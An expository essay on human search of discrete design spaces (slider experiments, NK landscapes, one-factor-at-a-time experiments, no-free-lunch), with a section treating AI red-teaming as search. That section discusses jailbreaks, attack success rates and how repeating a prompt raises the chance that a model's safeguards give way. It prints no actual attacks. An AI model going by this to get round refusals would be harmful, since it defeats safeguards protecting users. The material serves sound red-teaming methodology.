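# How people search discrete design spaces, and what this implies for red-teaming strategy

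## Design spaces, limited trials and red-teaming

A design space is the set of all combinations of settings that a designer could choose. It is discrete when each setting takes one value from a limited list, such as one of five bolt sizes or one of three ways for a program to store its data. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added setting, and building or simulating even one design often takes time and money. People therefore often have to find a good design in only a few trials, and engineers and psychologists have studied how they do it. Since late 2022, a similar-looking search has developed in artificial intelligence. Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail so that its developers can understand and fix the failures. They too face far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

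### Four sliders and ten trials

Take a machine with four sliders, each with five positions. Together they make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 designs. A person sets the sliders, presses a button and sees a number for how well the machine runs; the same settings always give the same number. One combination tried, with its result, is a trial, and the number of trials the person may make is the budget. With a budget of ten, the person will see 1.6% of the space. (Egan, Cagan and colleagues (2015), in *Synergistic human-agent methods for deriving effective search strategies*, gave engineering students a task of this shape, in which the sliders stood for properties of the proteins that drive muscle.)

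Two natural ways to measure how far apart two designs are is to count the sliders that differ or to add up the steps by which they differ. Two changes can be the same size on one measure and different sizes on the other. For example, moving one slider from position 1 to position 5 and moving all four sliders by one step each both add up to four steps, but the first changes only one slider.

In a one-change search, each new trial differs from an earlier one in a single setting. The design literature calls this univariate or one-factor-at-a-time search. It is attractive because if only one setting changed, that setting caused any change in the result. Local search means picking each new trial close to the best result so far, and global search means spreading trials over distant parts of the space. One-change search is often local, but someone might also vary one setting on a bad early design,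 far from the current best, to learn what that setting does.

A person who changes one slider from their best design so far, trial after trial, is not doing so by chance. Each of the four sliders can move to four other positions, so 16 of the 624 other designs (1 in 39, or about 2.6%) differ from any given design in one setting. A further 96 differ in two settings, 256 in three and 256 in all four, so a random pick changes at least three settings about 82% of the time. Over the nine trials after the first, someone picking at random would make an average of about 0.23 one-change moves from the best design so far, and would make two or more in only about one in fifty attempts at the whole task.

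The baseline depends on which moves are counted. If a move counts whenever it is one change away from *any* earlier trial, then by the tenth trial the nine earlier designs have up to 144 neighbours among the 616 designs still untried, or 23%. Even so, someone choosing at random would average at most about 1.2 such moves in a whole run. Egan and colleagues counted only moves one change away from the best design so far, and found that people made these far more often than a program that chose at random.

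An interaction, or coupling, exists when the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. Oven temperature and baking time interact. Suppose that 40 minutes at 200 °C makes a decent loaf and 25 minutes at 240 °C makes a better one. A baker who starts from the first combination and only raises the temperature will burn the loaf, and one who only shortens the time will get raw dough. The first combination is a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it even though a better combination exists.

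### Design as search, and the objections

The idea of a design space with one dimension for each decision is much older than the slider experiments. *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them* (Shaw and Petre, 2024) surveys its uses and includes an example of realistic size, Thomas Lane's 1990 thesis on user interfaces, which listed 25 functional dimensions with three to five alternatives each. That makes at least 3^25 combinations, or about 850 billion, which is far too many for a designer to examine individually.

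Shaw and Petre name the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell among those who described design as a search through a space of possible designs. On this view, a problem solver needs a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution, and a skilled one generates promising candidates early.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) proposed that a searcher forms an aspiration, a level that would be good enough, and stops at the first alternative that reaches it. He called this satisficing. With experience, aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. On the four sliders, somebody who hopes for 80 points and gets 83 on the fourth trial may stop with six trials left and never learn that 97 was available. Simon contrasted real decisions with the classical theory of rational choice, which requires a person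 to know every alternative and be able to compute its consequences. Another economist, George Stigler, had kept the classical theory but added a cost of searching, so that the searcher continues until another look would cost as much as it is likely to return. Simon objected that estimating those costs and returns would require a far better understanding of the situation than people have.

Another objection is that designers change the problem while they work on it. For *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine experienced industrial designers to think aloud for two and a half hours while they designed a litter system for a Dutch train. One designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails this way, and found it so backward that he made changing the toilets a new goal. Another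 designer widened the task from a bin to a whole system, found this awkward, and narrowed it again as time ran short. Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, a process they call co-evolution.

*Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (Dorst, 2006) drew the stronger conclusion that we cannot assume a design problem is fixed at any point in the process. Dorst was arguing against Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which held that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and that ill-structured problems require no new concepts. For Simon, a well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply the test, and a space that can represent every state the solver might consider. Dorst replied that two things can be different even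 if the line between them is hard to draw, which seems right as a point of logic.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. The sliders meet Simon's conditions because an experimenter built them so that no participant can remove a slider or decide that the machine should do something else. The objection therefore doesn't undermine results about sliders, but it does limit how far they apply to open briefs like the train. "Co-evolution" is also a popular but loose idea. *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, a literature review, found that writers use the word for a range of distinct concepts.

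### Red-teaming as a search

The term "red team" comes from military exercises, in which the red team plays the enemy. The term spread to information security and then to AI. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and describes their activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. The "manual" label is now out of date. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 used automated attackers and 38 relied on people.

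A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks and for other failures, such as confident falsehoods or biased answers, which an ordinary question from a well-meaning user can trigger.

Red-teaming resembles searching a design space in many ways. Red-teamers have a huge set of things to try and either limited time or a fixed number of queries. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Each attempt can build on the results of earlier ones. Some red-teamers think of their work as a search, and one interviewed by Inie and colleagues spoke of not getting "stuck in the local maxima".

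A prompt is free text with no predefined settings, so nothing in it determines what counts as one change. The number of words edited may not reflect how much the request changed, since swapping one word may alter the whole request and a complete rewrite may preserve it. A tester can impose a list of settings, such as topic, strategy and language, describe each attempt in those terms, and then count distances as before. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which could serve as such a list. But the distances then depend on the tester's description, and an attempt that fits no category is left out. Designers have a milder version of this problem, since Shaw and Petre treat any design space as a selection from a much larger space of possibilities.

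Feedback is usually poorer too. A searcher whose slider setting scores 62 after the last one scored 58 knows to keep going in that direction. A red-teamer who gets a refusal learns only that this attempt failed, and twenty refusals in a row may look alike even if one attempt nearly succeeded. Some replies do comply in part, though, and some automated methods feed a numeric score back into the attack. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a judge (a person, another model or a simple text match) marks each response as a success or not. They point out that the judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the behaviour of interest, and that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, which researchers increasingly question. This arrangement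 therefore fails Simon's first condition, that there be a definite test.

Language models also commonly sample their replies at random, so a model can refuse a prompt and then comply with the same prompt a minute later. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies to 100 harmful prompts repeatedly and estimated a separate probability of success for each prompt. This randomness undermines the main merit of one-change search, which is that it shows what each change does. If a prompt works 30% of the time, a red-teamer who sends it twice has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a refusal and then a success. If the red-teamer changed one word in between, they will credit the new word even though it had no effect. Repeated trials are wasted on the sliders, but a red-teamer has to repeat both versions of a prompt to learn what a change does, and that uses up the budget of trials.

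Finally, the target system may change during the search, whereas a slider setting in the design task keeps the same score. Developers follow what red-teamers publish and fix the weaknesses, so an input that worked last month may fail today.

### What the search is for

The larger difference between the two activities is probably their aim. A searcher may want the best single result, one success, or as many distinct failures as possible, and the best way to search depends on which of these they want.

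When only the best result counts, as in the slider task, nine poor trials don't matter if the tenth is excellent. It makes sense to explore at first and then improve the best design with small changes, as long as the searcher has not settled on a local optimum.

Many jailbreaking games require only one success. Inie and colleagues mention HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in which contestants almost always had to get a model to output one fixed sentence, and they wonder whether that goal shaped the contestants' strategies. When any success is as good as any other, it is correct to stop at the first one. Repeating a prompt also helps. If a prompt works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

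That example also shows why reports of the attack success rate, the most common figure in this field, should state whether it is the share of attempts or the share of targets on which a red-teamer succeeds. The prompt above has a rate of 5% over attempts but 92% over targets, with fifty tries at each target. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare rates counted in different ways, and that such comparisons do not support conclusions about which system is safer.

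The third aim, many distinct failures, is closest to the purpose of red-teaming, since developers cannot fix what nobody has found. Its measure is coverage, meaning how much of the space, or how many distinct kinds of failure, the trials have reached. Suppose one tester makes ten attempts and succeeds eight times, always with variants of the same trick, while another also makes ten and succeeds three times with three unrelated tricks. The first tester has the higher attack success rate, 80% against 30%, but has found only one kind of failure, while the second has found three. Staying near the best result so far, a sound habit for the designer, limits the first tester's coverage, although the seven extra variants help to show how broad the weakness is, and so what a fix must cover.

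Coverage is hard to measure because someone must decide when two failures are the same. Searchers are also poor judges of how new their finds are. All nine designers in Dorst and Cross's study thought of collecting newspapers separately from other litter, and each presented the idea as original. All 21 students given the same brief in an earlier study had the same idea. Counting by person would therefore give thirty discoveries of one idea. The organisers of an exercise also limit its coverage in advance. Some of the instructions that Feffer and colleagues collected ask people to find any bad behaviour, while others name a single area of risk. Feffer and colleagues therefore describe risk coverage as a design decision rather than a discovery.

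## Theory: when changing one setting at a time works and when it gets stuck

How well changing one setting at a time works depends mostly on how the settings interact. An example with three on/off switches, A, B and C, can show why. Each design is written as three digits, so 110 means A and B are on and C is off. At each step, the searcher checks all three single changes to the current design, makes the one that improves the score most, and stops if none improves it.

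| Start | Score | Moves | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 5 | none | 000 |
| 001 | 3 | 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 4 | 110 | 110 |
| 010 | 4 | 110 | 110 |
| 101 | 2 | 111, 110 | 110 |
| 011 | 2 | 111, 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 6 | 110 | 110 |
| 110 | 9 | none | 110 |

The best design is 110, with 9 points, but 000 is a local optimum. With C off, turning on A lowers the score by one point if B is off and raises it by five if B is on. Someone at 000 who tests A alone and then B alone will correctly conclude that each change lowers the score, and will never find 110.

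Two of the eight starts lead to 000 and six lead to 110, so one random start succeeds with probability 3/4. Two independent random starts both fail with probability 1/16, so at least one succeeds with probability 15/16, provided both climbs run to the end. Scoring two random designs and climbing only from the better one succeeds here with probability 3/4, no better than a single start, because 000 outscores most of the designs that lead to 110.

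The rule for choosing a move also matters. A searcher who takes any improving change at random, instead of the best one, will sometimes step from 100 to 000, and over all eight starts reaches 110 only half the time. But checking every neighbour takes many trials. In this space of only eight designs, a climb from 101 uses seven trials before the searcher can be sure that 110 is a peak. Climbing saves more trials in larger spaces, where the neighbours are a tiny fraction of all designs.

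### Landscapes with more or less interaction

A landscape is a design space together with the score of every design, and its peaks are the local optima. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, describe how to generate landscapes with any chosen amount of interaction. They wanted to model how antibodies improve by mutation, but experimenters have since given NK landscapes to people as search tasks.

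A design in the NK model has N settings, and its score is the average of N contributions, one from each setting. Each contribution depends on the setting's own value and the values of K other settings. If the settings are on/off, these values can combine in 2^(K+1) ways, and the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each combination. In Kauffman and Weinberger's example, with N=3 and K=2, the contributions at 000 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.47. Turning on the first setting changes all three, to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and raises the score to 0.83. This landscape has two local optima, 100 at 0.83 and 111 at 0.70.

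With K=0, the settings don't interact. Each has a better value regardless of the others, so the only local optimum is the best design. From a random start, about half the settings are wrong, and the searcher can fix them in any order. The search takes N+1 trials, one for the start and one for each setting.

At the other extreme, K=N−1, every setting affects every other. Changing one setting redraws every contribution to the score, so a design's score carries no information about its neighbours' scores. The scores of a design and its N neighbours are N+1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest, so the design is a local optimum with probability 1/(N+1). Kauffman and Levin (1987) derived this result in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, along with the expected number of local optima, 2^N/(N+1). For N=10 that is 1,024/11, or about 93 local optima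 among 1,024 designs, including the best design. Kauffman and Levin also found that when each design has many neighbours, a searcher who always takes the best change stops after fewer than two steps on average, even when starting from the worst design.

Allowing two settings to change at once reduces the number of local optima where a search can get stuck. For N=10, the expected number falls from 93 to about 18 by Kauffman and Levin's formula, but each design then has 55 neighbours to check instead of 10.

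Most real problems presumably lie between these extremes. Kauffman and Weinberger counted the local optima on simulated landscapes with 16 on/off settings and found an average of 26 for K=2, 184 for K=4, 1,109 for K=8 and 4,370 for K=15. (The formula gives 3,855 for the last case, and they could not explain the excess.)

Moderate interaction is less harmful than these counts suggest. With 96 settings, random uphill walks ended at an average score of 0.66 for K=0, 0.71 for K=2 and 0.58 when everything interacted, against 0.5 for a random design. The K=0 walks reached the best possible design, while the K=2 walks probably got stuck short of theirs. The K=2 walks still scored higher because interactions create better combinations as well as traps. At K=2 the highest peaks also lie near one another, and more starting points lead up to them than to the low peaks, though this pattern fades as K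 grows.

When there are several peaks, the one a local search reaches depends on where it starts. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied this idea to companies and other organisations, whose features also interact. In the model, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak local adaptation will find. When the environment changed, tightly coupled organisations often failed because they needed large reorientations to survive, while loosely coupled ones could adapt in small steps.

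### Trying designs at random

If a fraction p of all designs is good enough, a searcher who ignores the landscape and runs n independent random trials finds at least one good design with probability 1−(1−p)^n, by the same reasoning as for a repeated prompt. Ten trials have about a 40% chance of finding one of the best 5% of designs, since 1−0.95^10 ≈ 0.40. A 90% chance takes 45 trials.

This holds for any number of settings and any amount of interaction, so it is a useful minimum for comparing other methods. Random trials are a poor way to find something rare, though. On the four sliders, ten different random trials have only a 1.6% chance of including the single best design. If the sliders do not interact, a searcher who tries every position of each slider in turn, keeping the best, is certain to find that design in 17 trials (one for the start and four for each slider), while 17 random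 trials have a 2.7% chance. In ten trials, however, this searcher can settle only two sliders and try one new position on a third.

*Collective search on rugged landscapes* (Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu, 2016) compared local and random search in simulations on 15 landscapes with many peaks. Two were NK landscapes with N=20, and 13 were surfaces over a 1,001 by 1,001 grid. Each simulated searcher had 100 steps. Local search did better on both NK landscapes, and random search did better on all 13 surfaces.

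Barkoczi and colleagues suggest that NK peaks may draw in searchers from a wider area. Step size probably also matters. One change on the NK landscape alters a twentieth of the design, whereas one step on the grid moves a thousandth of the way across, so 100 local steps cover at most a tenth of its width. "Local" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far a single change goes. The best results came from groups whose members copied good solutions from one another and, when copying didn't help, searched locally 80% of the time and jumped to a random point the other 20%.

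### One factor at a time against balanced plans

Engineers have argued about one-factor-at-a-time search for decades. Statisticians mostly advised against it and preferred plans that fix all the trials in advance, especially orthogonal arrays. These are sets of trials in which each setting takes each of its values equally often.

One common array tests seven two-valued settings in eight trials, out of 128 possible designs. Each setting takes each value four times, and for any two settings, every pair of values occurs together, as in some software tests. The experimenter compares each setting's average result at one value with its average at the other, then combines the values with the better averages. A one-factor-at-a-time plan also needs eight trials, but it judges each setting by comparing just two results, so its estimates have four times the variance.

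The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage objected in 1947 that such plans run trials in regions of no interest, and that an experimenter looking for a maximum should adjust the plan as results come in. Nobody had worked out when this advice was right. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) set out to do so in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*. Their adaptive plan starts from some design and changes one setting. It keeps the change if the result is the best so far, otherwise reverses it, and then goes on to the next setting.

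Frey and colleagues collected 27 full factorial experiments, in which the original researchers had tested every combination of settings. The experiments covered processes such as welding, lamp-making and plasma spraying, and supplied 66 measured responses. Because every combination had a known result, Frey and colleagues could simulate both plans on the same data with equal numbers of trials. They ran each simulation 1,000 times at each of 11 levels of random measurement error, from no error to an error as large as the typical effect of the settings.

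Interaction strength here is the share of the variation between designs that the settings' separate effects don't explain. The table gives each plan's average gain as a percentage of the distance from the average design to the best one.

| Share due to interactions | No error: adaptive / array | Error half as large as effects | Error as large as effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
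| 0.1 to 0.25 | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 0.5 | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

The adaptive plan gained more than the array whenever the error was small (below about a quarter of the settings' effects) or the interactions were strong (above about a quarter of the variation). The array did better only when the error was large and the interactions were weak. Strong interactions hurt the adaptive plan, but they hurt the array far more, even though the usual complaint about one-factor-at-a-time plans is that they cannot detect interactions.

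One of the 27 experiments, on spraying a ceramic coating by detonating gas in a barrel, shows why. The aim was to make the coating less porous. Averaged over the other settings, a low detonation rate gave less porosity than a high one, so the array always led to the low rate and a porosity of about 2.15%. But the best of the 16 designs, at 1.02%, used the high rate, which worked better with the right gas mixture, a low gas flow and a short spraying distance. The adaptive plan tested the detonation rate with the other settings held at particular values, often good ones, so it sometimes found the 1.02% design. Without measurement error, the adaptive plan achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, against 75% for the array. When the error was as large as the effects, the adaptive plan's average fell to 52%, while the array's stayed near 75%.

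The 16 results also have only one local optimum under single changes, so when the adaptive plan missed the best design, it was because it ran out of trials before returning to a setting whose best value had changed. More trials would have fixed that, but they would not help someone trapped at 000 on the three switches.

Frey and Wang later developed a mathematical theory of the adaptive plan, which Frey, in *Design of Experiments*, a set of lecture slides, presents. The theory treats the effects of settings and of pairs of settings as random draws and asks how often the plan ends with a given interaction working in the searcher's favour. For the first two settings that the searcher changes, the probability is

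1/2 + (1/π) · arctan( σ_INT / √(σ_ME² + (n−2)σ_INT² + σ_ε²/2) )

where n is the number of settings and σ_ME, σ_INT and σ_ε are the typical sizes of the separate effects, the pairwise interactions and the measurement error. The value is always above one half if there is any interaction at all. With seven settings, no error and interactions half as large as the separate effects, it is about 60%. The reason is that the searcher decides on the second setting while the first is already at its chosen value, so the result includes the interaction between them. The searcher benefits from the interaction without ever identifying it. Frey (2008), in the abstract of a talk, *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, adds that the chances are especially good for large interactions, which are the ones that matter most.

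The slides also compare the two plans for seven settings when measurement error is as large as the separate effects. The adaptive plan does better than the array once interactions are about a quarter as large as the separate effects. A case study of a model electric aircraft supported the theory. It varied seven two-valued settings and used flight time as the score. A larger wing helped if the aircraft had two motors, and a larger propeller helped if the motor was geared down.

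There is also a practical argument for changing one setting at a time, because experiments may be cut short. Frey describes a farm equipment manufacturer that planned large blocks of experiments and left more than half of them unfinished. Plans had changed, resources had run short, or an early trial had produced something good enough, which is Simon's satisficing. In the 2003 simulations, most of the adaptive plan's improvement came in the first half of the trials, so stopping early would have lost relatively little, whereas an unfinished array is no longer balanced.

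I would not stretch these results very far beyond their conditions.

Each experiment in the sample had at most six settings, and nearly all the settings had two values. The simulated experimenter acted immediately on the array's averages, whereas statisticians often use an array to identify the important settings and then run further trials on those. An array also gives a better account of what each setting does, which may be as useful as the improvement itself.

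### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

On a fully random landscape, where neighbouring designs have unrelated scores, no search method can beat random sampling on average. David Wolpert and William Macready generalised this point in 1995 with the no-free-lunch theorem. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives its exact conditions. The theorem covers search methods that never try the same design twice, on a finite design space with a finite list of possible scores. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to designs, all such methods perform equally well on any measure that depends only on the scores observed.

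Suppose a searcher has tried four of the eight switch designs. Among all the ways of assigning scores to the designs that match those four results, the other four designs take every combination of scores equally often, so the results so far don't help the searcher choose where to look next. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates this by comparing a method that moves towards better scores with one that moves towards worse ones. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well.

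The theorem also holds for smaller sets of problems if all the problems in the set are equally likely and shuffling the scores among the designs always gives another problem in the set. The eight switch scores can be shuffled in 10,080 distinct ways. Every method that never repeats a design needs an average of 4.5 trials to find the 9 across all of these, according to Igel and Toussaint's formula.

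Most of those shuffles assign scores without regard to which designs are similar. Real problems are rarely like that, and Igel and Toussaint show that mild assumptions are enough to break the theorem's conditions, such as that there are fewer local optima than the maximum possible, or that the best design is never right next to the worst. Some method can then do better than another on average, though Igel and Toussaint promise only a small advantage.

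Wolpert stresses that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed does not, by itself, establish which method to use. A searcher who chooses local search needs some reason to think it suits the problems at hand, such as evidence that similar designs tend to score alike. Frey and colleagues' 66 responses provide such evidence for small engineering experiments. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) likewise found that groups of algorithms differed in efficiency on restricted sets of binary functions, and concluded that the theorem can be a poor guide in practice.

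### Choosing a search

Changing one setting at a time works well when similar designs score alike, results are fairly exact, and the searcher can see each result before choosing the next trial. It needs enough trials to vary every important setting. With fewer, the order matters, and a searcher who can guess which settings have the largest effects should start with those.

If the results are noisy and the settings mostly act separately, a balanced plan makes better use of the same trials. It is also the natural choice when all the trials must run at the same time, since nobody can adapt to earlier results. When noise and strong interactions occurred together in Frey and colleagues' simulations, the adaptive plan still did better, but it achieved less than 60% of the possible gain when the error was as large as the effects.

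Global search makes sense when good designs are fairly common but the searcher doesn't know where they are, or when single changes are too small to reach a good design within the budget. It also lets a searcher escape a local optimum by restarting from a distant design, changing several settings at once, or sometimes accepting a worse result, as simulated annealing does. These methods use trials that could have gone into improving the current best design, so they are worthwhile only if a better optimum exists and enough trials remain to reach it.

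All this assumes the searcher wants one good design. Someone who wants to find every peak, as a tester might want every distinct kind of failure, needs far more starts. In the three-switch example, two random starts reach the best design with probability 15/16 but find both peaks with probability only 3/8. The searcher needs nine starts for a better than 90% chance of finding both, because most climbs end at the peak the searcher already knows.

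## A laboratory study of one-change search refined by software agents

Egan and colleagues used the four sliders to study two questions that theory can't answer: how well people use one-change search, and whether they could learn to use it better. They recorded how students searched without guidance, wrote programs (software agents) that followed rules drawn from the best searches, and then gave the most successful rules to another group of students. Keeping a record of which direction each slider should move helped the programs much more than changing one slider at a time, which by itself helped little.

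### The task

Muscles contract because proteins called myosins pull on filaments of another protein, actin. Each myosin repeatedly attaches to a filament, pulls and lets go. The four sliders set the length of the myosin's lever arm, its attachment rate, its detachment rate and the number of myosins. A mathematical model used these settings to calculate how fast the filament moved, how much energy the system used and how many myosins were attached on average. The settings interact. For example, total energy use is the number of myosins multiplied by the energy each one uses, which depends on the other sliders.

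In the first phase, the students learned from a tutorial that they were designing myosin systems, but the researchers hid the biology in the tasks. They gave the sliders labels such as "Input A" and shuffled the labels between tasks, so that only the students' search strategy could help. In each task, the students looked for the highest or lowest value of one output, within one or two limits.

| Task | Goal | Limits | Valid designs |
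|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | Most myosins attached | At most 5.7 attached | About 50% |
| Speed | Fastest filament | Energy use of at most 2.3 ATP molecules per millisecond | About 50% |
| Two-limit | Fewest myosins attached | At most 5.4 attached; filament speed of at least 3.2 micrometres per second | About 25% |

Students had four minutes and ten trials per task, and all of them used all ten trials. The score was the performance of the student's best valid design divided by that of the best possible valid design, so a filament moving at 2 micrometres per second scored 0.5 if the fastest valid design reached 4. For the two-limit task, where lower is better, the researchers inverted the ratio. A design that broke a limit scored zero, but the student could see by how much it had failed. A table and a set of charts kept all earlier results on the screen.

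A pilot study with 16 students tested whether seeing results on the screen helped. On half of their tasks, they saw each result immediately, and on the other half they saw no results until after the eighth trial. When they saw results immediately, they found better designs, especially on the hardest task, and made smaller changes. Their scores did not improve from one task to the next, so practice alone seemed to make little difference.

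### What the more successful students did

The first phase proper had 31 mechanical engineering undergraduates. One student's record on the two-limit task shows what the researchers were looking for. The student began with every slider in the middle, which failed because too many myosins were attached. In each of the next three trials, the student changed three or four sliders at once. All three failed, but the last came closest to being valid, and from there the student changed one slider at a time. A longer lever arm made the design worse. A lower attachment rate gave the first valid design, with a score of 0.41. A higher detachment rate raised the score to 0.48, and removing some myosins raised it to 0.58. Removing many more made the filament too slow. On the last trial, the student put half of those back and reached 0.72.

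Egan and colleagues took three measurements from records like this one. They added up the slider steps between each new trial and the best design so far, and they counted the moves that changed only one slider of that best design. Third, they tried to measure whether students used what they had learned. They assumed a student knew a slider's effect once the student had tried a design that differed from some earlier trial only in that slider. They then counted a student as applying this knowledge if the student later changed only that slider of the best design so far, in the direction that should help. The student above got credit for two such moves, both at the end. Nobody asked the students what they had noticed, so this measure shows only that their moves were consistent with having learned something.

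For each task, the researchers then compared the top quarter of searches, about eight students, with the bottom quarter and with a program that tried ten different designs at random. The top quarter averaged about 0.9 or more on every task, and the bottom quarter always did worse than the random program. The middle half did slightly better than the program on the capped task and about the same on the two harder tasks, even though students saw a result after every trial and the program ignored its results.

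The top quarter's lead over the random program is less impressive than it looks, because Egan and colleagues selected these searches for their high scores but compared them with the average random run. The best quarter of random runs would beat that average too. Comparing the top and bottom quarters is more useful because it shows how their behaviour differed.

On every task, the top quarter stayed closer to their best design so far. The gap was widest on the two-limit task, where the bottom quarter jumped around more than the random program did. The top quarter also made many more one-change moves from their best design on the capped and two-limit tasks, but the groups did not differ significantly on the speed task. All groups applied their knowledge more often than expected by chance, and the top quarter did so most, but individuals varied so much that Egan and colleagues call this only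 a suggestive trend.

These are correlations, and staying close to a good design may partly be a result of having found one. A student whose first designs all fail has no good design to stay near and a reason to try somewhere else. Many of the worst searches on the two-limit task had scores near zero, and the researchers suggest that students searched more widely when their designs were invalid. A program avoids this problem because it follows its rule whether or not the early trials go well.

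### Turning the habits into rules

Egan and colleagues wrote three rules, one for each habit. Under the "nearby" rule, the program could change any number of sliders, as long as the new design was within a set total number of steps from the best so far. Under the "one-change" rule, it changed one randomly chosen slider of the best design so far. The "learn and apply" rule also changed one slider at a time, but it used the results to decide what to do next:

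1. Try a first design.
2. Pick a slider that has not had a test yet, and move it alone to another position. Choose both the slider and the position at random, and leave the other sliders as they are in the best design so far. Note whether each output rises or falls.
3. Repeat step 2 until every slider has had its test. With four sliders, this uses five trials, including the first.
4. With the remaining trials, change one slider of the best design so far in the direction that should improve the score according to the notes. If that design still breaks a limit, choose a direction that should reduce the violation instead.

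If no untried design fitted its rule, the program tried a random one. The learn and apply rule saves trials, because testing each slider once takes five trials, while trying every position of every slider would take 17. But the searcher has to assume that a slider that raised the score once will do so again after the other sliders have moved. If an interaction between sliders reversed one slider's effect, the searcher's notes would be misleading.

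The researchers ran each program 2,500 times on each task, so luck barely affected the averages. They also added three tasks of the same types, in case a rule happened to suit one task. In all, they tried over a thousand variants, which differed in the rule, the first design, the number of random trials that followed it, and how many sliders' effects the program could learn. Some variants simulated an expert by starting with information on whether each slider raised, lowered or did not affect each output, so they could skip steps 2 and 3.

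The table gives the average scores of some of these programs. The programs that follow a rule began with all sliders in the middle, unless the table lists a random start.

| Program | Capped | Speed | Two-limit | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Nearby, at most two steps | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| One-change | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Learn and apply | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
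| Learn and apply, random start | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Expert, three random trials after the first | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Across all six tasks, changing one slider at a time scored only 0.02 more than choosing at random. Using the results to choose a direction added another 0.10, and knowing the directions in advance added a further 0.05. The small gain from changing one slider at a time makes sense, because a random change is as likely to move the slider the wrong way as the right way. The main benefit of a one-change move is learning what the slider does, and the one-change program did not use that information.

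The value of expert knowledge is a little uncertain. In one comparison, Egan and colleagues found a negligible difference in final scores between programs that learned the directions and programs that already knew them, but the best variants of each scored 0.79 and 0.84. In both comparisons, the expert programs reached good designs sooner, so the knowledge would matter more to someone with fewer than ten trials.

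### Why a few random trials can help

The speed task did not fit this pattern. In the researchers' first comparison, where every program started from a random design, the random program beat all three rules. It only narrowly beat learn and apply, as both scored 0.63 to two decimal places. When learn and apply started from the middle instead, its score on this task fell by 0.14, to 0.49. On the two-limit task, starting from the middle raised its score by the same amount.

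Egan and colleagues think that the speed task has many poor local optima. Nothing limits the speed, so a searcher keeps making the filament faster until the design reaches the energy limit. From there, any single change that adds speed breaks the limit, and any that saves energy slows the filament. A better design may exist, but getting to it takes two changes at once.

The capped task limits the same output that the searcher is trying to raise, so any design just under the limit is close to the best. The two-limit task has half as many valid designs, so it has fewer places to get stuck. Its detachment-rate slider is also easy to set, because the change that improves the score moves the design away from both limits.

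This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They do not report how many local optima each task had, although a computer could have counted them almost instantly among 625 designs.

If the trouble is getting stuck near a poor start, a few random trials should help by offering better starts. On the speed task, adding three random trials after the first raised the expert program's score from 0.54 to 0.66, slightly above the random program's. But they lowered its score on each of the other five tasks by 0.02 to 0.07, and its average over all six fell by about 0.02. For learn and apply, adding one random trial after the first raised the speed-task score by 0.04 but lowered the average by about 0.01.

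Random trials are a greater drawback for a searcher who still has to learn the directions. Three random trials, the first design and the four tests use eight of the ten trials, which leaves two for applying the knowledge instead of five. Random trials are also less likely to produce a usable start when valid designs are rare. Three random designs include at least one valid design about 88% of the time if half of all designs are valid, but only about 58% if a quarter are.

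Research on optimisation software supports the same conclusion, though the early trials serve a different purpose there. In model-based optimisation, a program tries an initial set of designs, fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of the others, and uses the model to choose each further trial. *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes one such software package, explains that the model may be useless if the initial set is too small, and that too large a set uses up the available trials.

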